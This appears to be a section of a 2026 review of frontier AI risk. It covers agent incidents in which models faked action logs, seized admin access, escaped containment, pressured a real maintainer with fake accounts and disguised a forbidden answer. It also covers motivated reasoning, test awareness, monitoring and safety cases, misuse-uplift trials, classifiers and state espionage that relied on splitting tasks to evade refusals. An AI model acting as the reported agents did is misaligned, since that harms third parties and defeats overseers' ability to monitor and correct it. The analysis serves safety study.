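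- The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was the other model in the attack.

METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, so the account may be too charitable. METR also can't rule out that the model misled it.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. METR found faked records of actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, all apparently small trials. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both could be right if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, but neither report establishes whether they do.

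People had missed earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the test, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 4 July, agents overloaded an internal service. OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. The company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

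### Replaying the UK test

AISI's incident later that month involved far fewer agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the agent called the people it was targeting "personas", as though the testers had invented them.

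If the model had acted only because it mistook real people for characters in an exercise, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, an agent periodically condenses its progress into a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses and no internet access. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether an attack would hurt anyone.

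After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked just as often as before. Even with all 16 additions, it continued to attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples. They note that such an order would normally come from the user or developer, and that a model might give an order from them more weight than a line in its own notes.

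The same gap appeared in six of the seven models tested, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three, all made by Anthropic. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs included any reasoning about real harm. Mythos 5 also gave poor justifications. It often took a settings file for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

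Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. A model that was merely confused should sometimes err towards caution, so the fact that the errors all went the other way is good evidence against a simple mistake. But the replays were simulations, and a model that had noticed this would have been right to say so, even if its arguments for it were bad.

### Training models to behave

Alignment training is meant to give a model the aims and limits its developer intends. The replays suggest that it can be more effective at changing what a model says than what it does. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found something similar in 2025. After standard safety training on chat conversations, their cheating model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

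Anthropic has had some success in getting good behaviour to carry over to situations unlike those in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misconduct almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. The improvement carried over even though advising someone is quite different from facing the choice oneself. Training on examples that closely resembled the test also raised the test score, but separate audits showed no improvement, so the model seems to have learned to pass the test rather than to behave better in general.

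By December, Anthropic was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affected only a narrow range of situations. This is compatible with the earlier piece, which describes the methods that carried over best in particular experiments, while Lindsey describes general experience. Together they suggest that developers have to check whether training in one setting holds in another.

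Long tasks are a particular weakness. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI found that one of its models retained instructions less reliably as a run went on, and changed the training to correct this. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also built a test of how often its models break into systems outside their task. Preliminary results showed that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Such simple measures may therefore prevent a lot of bad behaviour, but OpenAI's researchers were not using them in July.

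A better-trained model can still pose more risk overall. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic described an earlier version of Mythos as both its best-aligned model to date and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares it to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but leads clients to more dangerous places. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does ten times the damage each time, the expected harm is five times greater.

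### Tests that models recognise

Developers test models before release partly to find out whether alignment training has worked. These tests are reliable only if the model behaves as it would in use, but newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

In AISI's replays, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 produced no attacks. This could be due to better training or to test awareness. The model's reasoning more often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and models that wrote this generally did not attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement in newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues attribute only part of the improvement to test awareness. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognised the simulation so often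 that they could learn little from its behaviour.

A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, if it breaks rules because it has correctly concluded that nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence, even when the model says that it is in a simulation. The July incident supports their recommendation, because Mythos 5 said that it was in a simulation when the people involved were real. Testers, too, can mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, where they broke into other organisations' systems.

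Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might reveal what a model has recognised but not written down. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that accompany particular ideas. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published test results for an early version of Mythos, describes how the model accidentally saw an answer it was not allowed to use. It submitted the answer but widened the stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. Patterns that researchers had associated with avoiding suspicion and rationalising theft were active at the time.

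OpenAI routinely uses a related method. Its monitors check a model's internal activity at each piece of text it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This could help detect motivated reasoning, because a monitor that reads only the model's written justification may accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident for that reason. However, people label these internal patterns after studying examples, and a pattern that accompanies deceit in those examples may mean something else in an unfamiliar task.

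### Isolation, halting and safety cases

Isolation can prevent attacks whatever the model's aims, because a model that can't reach anything outside its test environment can't attack a stranger, either by accident or on purpose. AISI's agents were not isolated, since they had open internet access, while OpenAI's agents got past the barriers it had in place.

OpenAI responded with two pauses. In August it disclosed that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks. Under new rules announced at the same time, monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must then pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*,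 2026). Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause.

On 20 September another OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the mechanism for stopping it also failed. OpenAI responded to these faults by suspending the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. The case for slowing development in general depends more on companies' rules and incentives than on particular faults like these.

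OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current safeguards. Frontier training runs have no live internet connection, the company's strongest models continually search for holes in the containment, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

In both July incidents, though, people took far longer to notice the problem than to stop it. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until the 19th. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of a security alert, but the agents had already been misbehaving for three days. The 30-minute target for alerts therefore probably matters more than the 35 seconds for halting, provided that monitoring can identify misbehaviour.

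Checking an AI model's actions one at a time may not reveal unwanted behaviour. OpenAI describes a long-running internal model that worked around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable. The company paused its internal use of the model and introduced monitoring to assess where a whole sequence of actions is leading.

The November arrangements also include safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach outside systems, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could then stop it before it caused serious harm. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged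 that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

A safety case written in early July could easily have described the isolation of the ExploitGym agents as adequate. But it would have listed assumptions that someone could challenge, including the assumption that agents working separately could not communicate. The company's own records from May and June already contradicted this last assumption. A safety case can also look stronger than it is if its claims share a weakness. For example, when a model recognises that it is being tested, the evidence that it behaves well and the evidence that monitors would catch it misbehaving both become less reliable.

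### Investigating what went wrong

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log every serious case of agents defying their users or developers, and independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of the worst cases. Aviation authorities similarly don't leave crash investigations to the airline. METR had already documented 44 incidents across four large developers by May 2026.

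METR says investigators need, among other things, to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. At OpenAI, it interviewed staff and received a large set of transcripts, but it could not run the main model or examine its training. The explanation that cheating was rewarded and probing grew during training therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is more believable because it is detailed and unflattering, but nobody outside the company has checked it. An embedded evaluator would at least not have to negotiate access after something had gone wrong.

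Investigations can also discourage disclosure. METR says it kept in mind while drafting that a harsh report might make other developers less willing to give outsiders access, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who relies on voluntary access faces the same problem.

### From incidents to loss of control

Some people see the events of July as early signs of a catastrophe in which AI systems permanently escape human control. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

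1. Agents pursued their tasks by means that nobody had authorised and that affected real people.
2. Training had rewarded the persistence and probing behind this, and developers will go on wanting persistent agents.
3. Models are becoming more capable.
4. So a model may eventually pursue an unintended aim so capably that people can't stop it.

The first three steps have good support. The dispute is mostly about whether the fourth follows.

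Sceptics point first to the test conditions. The programmer Simon Willison said AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies while running an evaluation" with the safety filters off, which puts the responsibility on the testers. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. It also reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, although the embarrassment to everyone involved makes that hard to believe. According to Forkast, Anthropic called its own July incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

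The aims were also modest. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic was "fairly confident" that an early version of Mythos, which behaved similarly, was taking unwanted shortcuts on its assigned tasks and had no hidden goals. *The Hot Mess of AI* gives a more general reason to doubt that models are pursuing long secret plans, since a model whose errors become more scattered over longer tasks is poorly suited to carrying one out.

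The missing instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in the replays after reading an instruction not to. Switching off filters makes a test unlike ordinary use, but developers routinely switch them off for their newest and least understood models, so an accident could well begin under those conditions. The 481 million transcripts included many in which an agent had no opportunity to attack anyone. In AISI's difficult hacking test, the figure for Mythos 5 was nine runs in 43.

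A modest goal does not guarantee safe behaviour. Agents trying to pass a test gathered passwords, acquired administrator rights, recruited other agents and experimented with falsifying their records. Those steps would be useful for almost any goal, so researchers who worry about loss of control have long expected them even from systems that do not seek power for its own sake.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how close models are to loss of control. It scores each model on misaligned motive, capability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the three scores. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 give a result of 0.2. If better monitoring cut the last score to 0.1, the result would fall to 0.04. Across 13 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with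 how often the models pursued a harmful aim undetected in 400 simulated cases. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57.

This is evidence that the three ingredients matter together, but part of the correlation comes from the study's design, because each scenario combined things that the score already measured. The monitor was also an older model, GPT-4.1. Simulated failures end with the simulation, so the study can't show how often such failures would become irreversible.

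In July, people did regain control. AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the alert, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. This is the sceptics' best point, though luck may have helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, before anyone at OpenAI had realised that an attack was under way, many of the agents on the company's message board stopped at the same time, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why they stopped.

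The incidents suggest that further damaging accidents are likely, especially inside developers' own research systems. They are much weaker evidence for a permanent loss of control, which would also require agents to keep running on computers that nobody could switch off. The agents that remained on 13 July showed no sign of this. When their stolen credentials stopped working, one reported this on the message board and others wrote that they would wait.

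## Misuse by individuals and small groups

The argument that frontier models will lead to more deliberate harm is short:

1. Some people want to cause great harm.
2. Most of them lack the skill.
3. Frontier models supply skill.
4. So more of these people will succeed.

The first two steps have precedents. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to kill people with anthrax in 1993 and failed, although it had money and its own laboratories. Two years later it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground.

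The second step fits terrorism better than ordinary crime. A swindler who can already write a convincing message is limited mainly by how many people he can write to in a day. A model saves him labour more than it adds to his skill, so it raises the number of attempts rather than the chance that each one works.

The conclusion also depends on conditions beyond the three steps above. Lack of skill must be what was holding people back, rather than lack of materials or fear of arrest. Would-be attackers must get past the developer's safeguards, and defenders must gain less from the same models than attackers do. The part of the argument that researchers can measure, at least roughly, is how much skill a model passes on.

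### Uplift and marginal risk

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers outside AI safety use "uplift" for any gain in human performance, so a trial that reports uplift on a biology test does not necessarily show greater danger. Marginal risk is the extra harm expected from releasing a particular model, given everything else already available.

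The table applies both ideas to two kinds of misuse. All the figures are invented, and chosen so that the totals match.

| Invented figures | Mass-casualty attack | Online fraud |
|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 20 | 200,000 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.05% | 10% |
| Chance of success with the model | 0.2% | 40% |
| Damage per success | $100 billion | $50,000 |
| Expected yearly harm without the model | $1 billion | $1 billion |
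| Expected yearly harm with the model, no safeguards | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Expected yearly harm if safeguards block every request from 90% of the people | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

In the last row, 18 of the 20 would-be attackers are back to a 0.05 per cent chance of success each year, and two still have a 0.2 per cent chance. Together they would be expected to carry out 0.013 successful attacks a year, each causing $100 billion in damage. The model's marginal risk is therefore $3 billion a year without safeguards and $0.3 billion with them.

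Although the expected harm is the same in both columns, the two problems need different safeguards. Even with safeguards, there would be 26,000 successful frauds a year, so developers, banks and the police would continually see which tricks were working. Each successful fraud costs someone $50,000, which a bank might refund. Developers can reasonably let most requests through, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts afterwards, especially since a swindler's message can look just like a friend's.

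Nobody can learn from mistakes in that way with the mass-casualty attack. On these figures, the chance of ten years without a successful attack is 67 per cent if the developer has no safeguards and 88 per cent if it has them. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards worked. The developer has to test them in advance and set them to stop the first attempt, which also means blocking many people who meant no harm.

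The risk a new model adds depends heavily on what counts as already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing how much an early version of the company's Beam model and Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The plans made with Beam scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

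The comparison is reasonable, because withholding Beam would achieve little if the same people could get the same help from Kimi K3. But small increases in risk compound if every developer compares its model with the latest rival. If five releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20 per cent, together they raise it to about 2.5 times its original level, and none of the five developers would have reported much marginal risk.

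### Two trials of novices

Early studies of biological misuse found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested 100 people with GPT-4 and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over internet access. RAND found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Two studies from February 2026 used much better models and seem to contradict each other.

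*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

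Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core wet-lab tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without it. The result surprised almost everyone who had forecast it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions that 77 forecasters and specialists made beforehand. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent would complete the tasks with AI and 12 per cent without. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 40 and 30 per cent.

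The trial does not rule out that the models helped, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of its members learned to keep human cells alive, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Hong and colleagues estimate, from a post hoc analysis pooling all five tasks, that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean the models slightly hindered people, to 2.62, which would mean they more than doubled people's chances.

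The other study found a clear uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to over 17 per cent with AI. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy with AI was about three and a half times as high. Novices with AI beat experts working without it on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. The design was weaker than in the laboratory trial, because most of the question sets were answered by ten participants who simply alternated between working with and without AI.

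Both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. The tasks differed. Growing cells requires steady hands, clean technique and the ability to recognise unhealthy cells, which answering a question does not. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Errors also matter more in the laboratory than in a test, because a single one can ruin days of work rather than lose one mark. When participants had to choose particular DNA fragments and chemicals, the models often gave them wrong ones, and a novice has no way of telling. Because a person has to complete every stage, help with growing cells does not raise the completion rate if nearly everyone fails the next stage.

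A result from one of the computer tasks supports this. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper for a virology problem, and the people with AI did no better than those without it. The models may have been most useful for finding and sorting information, which is a smaller part of laboratory work than of the computer tasks.

Neither study settles how dangerous AI-assisted novices are. The laboratory supplied all the equipment and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. But a determined attacker might also practise for longer than eight weeks and make better use of the models than the 40 per cent of participants who never gave them a picture. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that people overestimate the importance of hands-on skill. They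 also describe laboratory robots following instructions that a model had written, which could eventually make such skill less important.

Both studies are also out of date. Four new frontier models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), suggests repeating such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, comparable to a leading biology benchmark. People who could run it were scarce, and it took a team of four more than a year.

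People with some biology training or laboratory access may be a greater concern than novices. Chan and colleagues expect someone with basic university training in biology to gain more than a complete beginner, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. An insider at a laboratory already has the equipment and a reason to be there. A trial of experts would be more informative about such people, but METR points out that experts are harder to recruit and that success in original research is harder to define.

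### Hacking and fraud

Developers' reports on hacking describe many attackers, but they lack the control groups used in the biology trials, which involved no attackers.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyse 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They score each account on how threatening its owner is, how much the model contributed and how much damage was done or possible. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 69 per cent were developing tools such as malware. The 6.5 per cent who used the model to move around inside a network after breaking in had the highest average scores.

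An account holder's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), as one would expect if models supply skill to people who lack it. The rise over the year is harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, and the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and knew a good deal about. The score also measures how concerning a case is rather than the losses it caused.

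Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The report also describes a lone French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties and media organisations and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

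Anthropic says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. It is in a good position to judge, but criminals were stealing data on a large scale long before they had AI, and nobody knows how far these people would have got without it. Still, there are good reasons to expect more uplift in hacking than in biology. The work is done entirely on computers, almost nothing is lost when an attempt fails, and an agent gets feedback within seconds.

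The fraud in the same report required very little model capability. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps whose advertising promised real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep the conversation going. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and reassure suspicious users. This is misuse rather than ordinary company deployment because the studio set out to deceive its customers.

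A human could have written any one of those messages. The model let the studio hold thousands of conversations at once, so a test of its skill at deception would have missed most of the uplift.

### Forecasts of an AI-enabled attack

There is far less evidence about terrorism, so assessments rely on forecasts. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects terrorist groups to use commercial and open-source models, particularly for propaganda and recruitment, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Anthropic has started to do so with new classifiers that cover high-yield explosives and weapons development. It also banned a small freelance team in Russia that was using Claude to build software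 for a swarm of armed drones.

Forecasters expect uplift in the laboratory to translate only partly into harm. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after respondents saw the results of the laboratory trial. Respondents then imagined a future trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. That fivefold uplift raised the median to only 0.7 per cent. Presumably they thought that other obstacles would still stop most attackers and that many outbreaks would be accidents.

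The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, works backwards from a hypothetical major cyber, biological or chemical attack to consider which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

Falsifiable predictions are welcome on this subject because most warnings are too vague to be proved wrong. But a prediction about how an attack will happen can be properly tested only if one occurs. A predicted yearly probability can be compared with the outcome at the end of the year, but one year's outcome cannot distinguish between similar estimates. Whether or not there is an outbreak in 2028, the result would be compatible with both 0.2 and 0.3 per cent.

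### Safeguards inside the model

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five practices developers currently rely on: filtering the training data, training the model further, monitoring, controlling access, and testing before release. Developers use the tests to judge how strong the other four need to be. According to METR, classifiers against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to prove the danger before starting work will not have them ready in time.

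The first safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which should make the model less able to help any user with it. Evo 2's developers trained their specialised model on DNA instead of ordinary text, and left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later trained the finished model on 110 such viruses and recovered some of the missing ability. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not enough. But the recovered ability was modest, and recovering it took data and expertise that a novice wouldn't have. Filtering also makes the model less useful to people like vaccine researchers, who need it to work with the same viruses.

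Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, works best when the harm is obvious. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from a group building tools to steal passwords, but refused less often when the group split the work into small pieces that each looked harmless. The dating-app personas stayed in character in almost every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few exchanges, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway.

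Refusals also inconvenience honest people, since the same question about a virus may come from a student or an attacker. In the computer-based trial, 89.6 per cent of the novices with AI gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards, though some may have got round a refusal without mentioning it. Zhang and colleagues observe that plausible but wrong answers may deter attackers better than refusals, because a refusal prompts them to look elsewhere. This would be hard to defend as a policy, because the model would also give deliberately false answers to legitimate scientists, some of whom might act on them.

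A classifier is a separate program that reads a request or the model's reply and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Unlike a refusal, it doesn't depend on the main model's judgement. Anthropic gives five examples from biology, all involving working scientists, several with links to a state. It doesn't claim that any of them intended harm, so the cases provide little evidence about terrorists, but they do show what classifiers can and can't do.

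In one case, classifiers blocked every request for help with a grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. In another, they limited a researcher working on bird flu to two of Anthropic's weaker models, which provided mostly clerical help. They hardly obstructed two researchers working on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction, and their research was new and could equally lead to painkillers. A platform serving the first group began sending requests that Claude would refuse to another developer's model.

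Classifiers can block many more innocent people than guilty ones because there are so many more innocent people. Suppose a million people ask about biology and 100 of them have bad intentions. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the bad requests and wrongly blocks only 1 per cent of the others will stop 95 attackers and 9,999 honest users. That may be worth it to prevent a pandemic weapon, but an equally accurate classifier would not be worth using against most scams.

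### Accounts, bans and identity checks

A developer that can see all of an account's activity is more likely to notice a harmful task that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. It can also limit repeated attempts. If a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests at random, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. If the developer closes the account after three refusals, the chance falls to 14 per cent.

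That calculation assumes a banned person can't open another account, but many do. The operators of the platform in the virus case were back within days of Anthropic banning them. Others don't need an account of their own. The activist who attacked the political parties ran his campaign for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so his activity blended in with theirs. People also keep whatever they built before they were banned.

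Monitoring reduces privacy because a developer can only investigate conversations that it keeps. Some business customers have contracts under which nobody stores their data, and the platform in the virus case used a service of this kind to hide what its users were asking.

NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* describes it as encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted every case in its report, and argues that such efforts make the risks manageable. But a company can report only the misuse it finds, so Anthropic's report could not include cases that went undetected.

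Identity checks let a developer offer more capabilities to people it has reason to trust. Anthropic uses a verification programme for some risky security work so that professionals who defend networks can keep using its models. It now argues that trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological capabilities, because classifiers can't detect a scientist's intent. The argument is persuasive, but it is based on the failures of other safeguards, and there is little public evidence yet of how well these programmes keep dangerous people out.

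Checks on who can use a company's model would be least effective against insiders, who can pass any check honestly, and thieves using someone else's credentials. They also impose paperwork and delays on honest users. An independent researcher, or a student in a country the company does not serve, may get no access.

### Staged release and Project Glasswing

A developer can also give a new model to a few trusted organisations before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, so that these organisations could find and repair flaws in their software before criminals had anything comparable. Guru and colleagues add that delaying wider release lets Anthropic study the model's offensive abilities and design safeguards. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with stronger restrictions.

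How much this achieves depends partly on how unusual the model was. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If other developers kept to the trend, defenders had roughly seven months' head start. Overloaded open-source maintainers could need much of that time to repair even the flaws they already knew about.

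In its September report, Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging for Fable, which anyone can use, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos because few people had access to it.

Restricting a model can also make it a target. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated goal of obtaining a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It did not get the model, but it stole other access keys from at least one company. Among honest users, small organisations outside the programme lose most from a staged release, because they have to wait for the new tool even if their software has many security flaws.

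### Barriers outside the model

Someone who has all the help they want from a model still needs physical DNA to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Many laboratories order their DNA from commercial suppliers, which can compare each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. This check works regardless of which model the customer used, if any.

Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into something that can grow. Their main concern is that screening has relied heavily on similarity to known threats, while AI tools can now design sequences that have the same function but look quite different. Benchtop machines also let some users make DNA without placing an order. Legitimate customers may face questions and delays when a harmless order resembles a known threat. It is hard to say how many attackers screening stops, and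 the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues can't help estimate this because they gave participants the materials.

Fraud schemes face their own set of checks. The dating apps had to pass review by Apple's and Google's app stores, and did so by displaying a different version during reviews. They also needed a way to take payment, which gives banks and card companies a chance to intervene even when every message looks innocent.

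These outside barriers matter most with open-weight models, whose use the developer can't monitor.

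## Use by states

A state controls the police, regulators and courts that restrain its criminals, and it can usually ignore those of other countries. It can also spend more than a criminal and wait longer, because it doesn't need a quick income. An intelligence service can work for a year to get into one ministry and then stay there quietly. Domestic law may authorise its work, and secrecy rules may keep judges, journalists and the model's developer from finding out. A government can also compel a company to help. Chinese law has required organisations to support the state's intelligence work since 2017. In February 2026 the US defense secretary threatened to use a Korean War-era law to obtain a model without its developer's restrictions, and the US government has since pressed developers over model releases and cryptography research.

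The safeguards that can work against misuse by a state depend on its relationship with the developer. A foreign intelligence service may use a model against the developer's wishes or try to steal it, and the developer's own government will usually help to prevent this. Detection, computer security and export controls suit that situation. They do little when a government uses a model under contract or runs its own model against its citizens. In those cases, only the law and the people who carry out the government's orders can restrain it.

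### Spying with a rented model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic could confirm only a handful of successful break-ins.

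The group's operators chose the targets and left 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to AI agents. They stepped in at a few points, for example to approve an attack or decide which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, an agent worked for one to four hours and its human supervisor for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one supervisor could run about 25 to 30 agents if nobody had to check the results.

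People had to check Claude's results because it often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is a smaller obstacle for a state than for a lone hacker, because a state can pay analysts to check the output.

To get Claude's help, the operators pretended to work for security firms testing their clients' defences and divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate. The sustained volume of activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

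Anthropic is the only source for the attribution and for the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, which measures the share of the work the model did, not how often the attacks succeeded. Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source ones. The campaign is good evidence that a model lets a spy service attempt more break-ins with the same staff, but weaker evidence that the service got in anywhere it couldn't have reached before.

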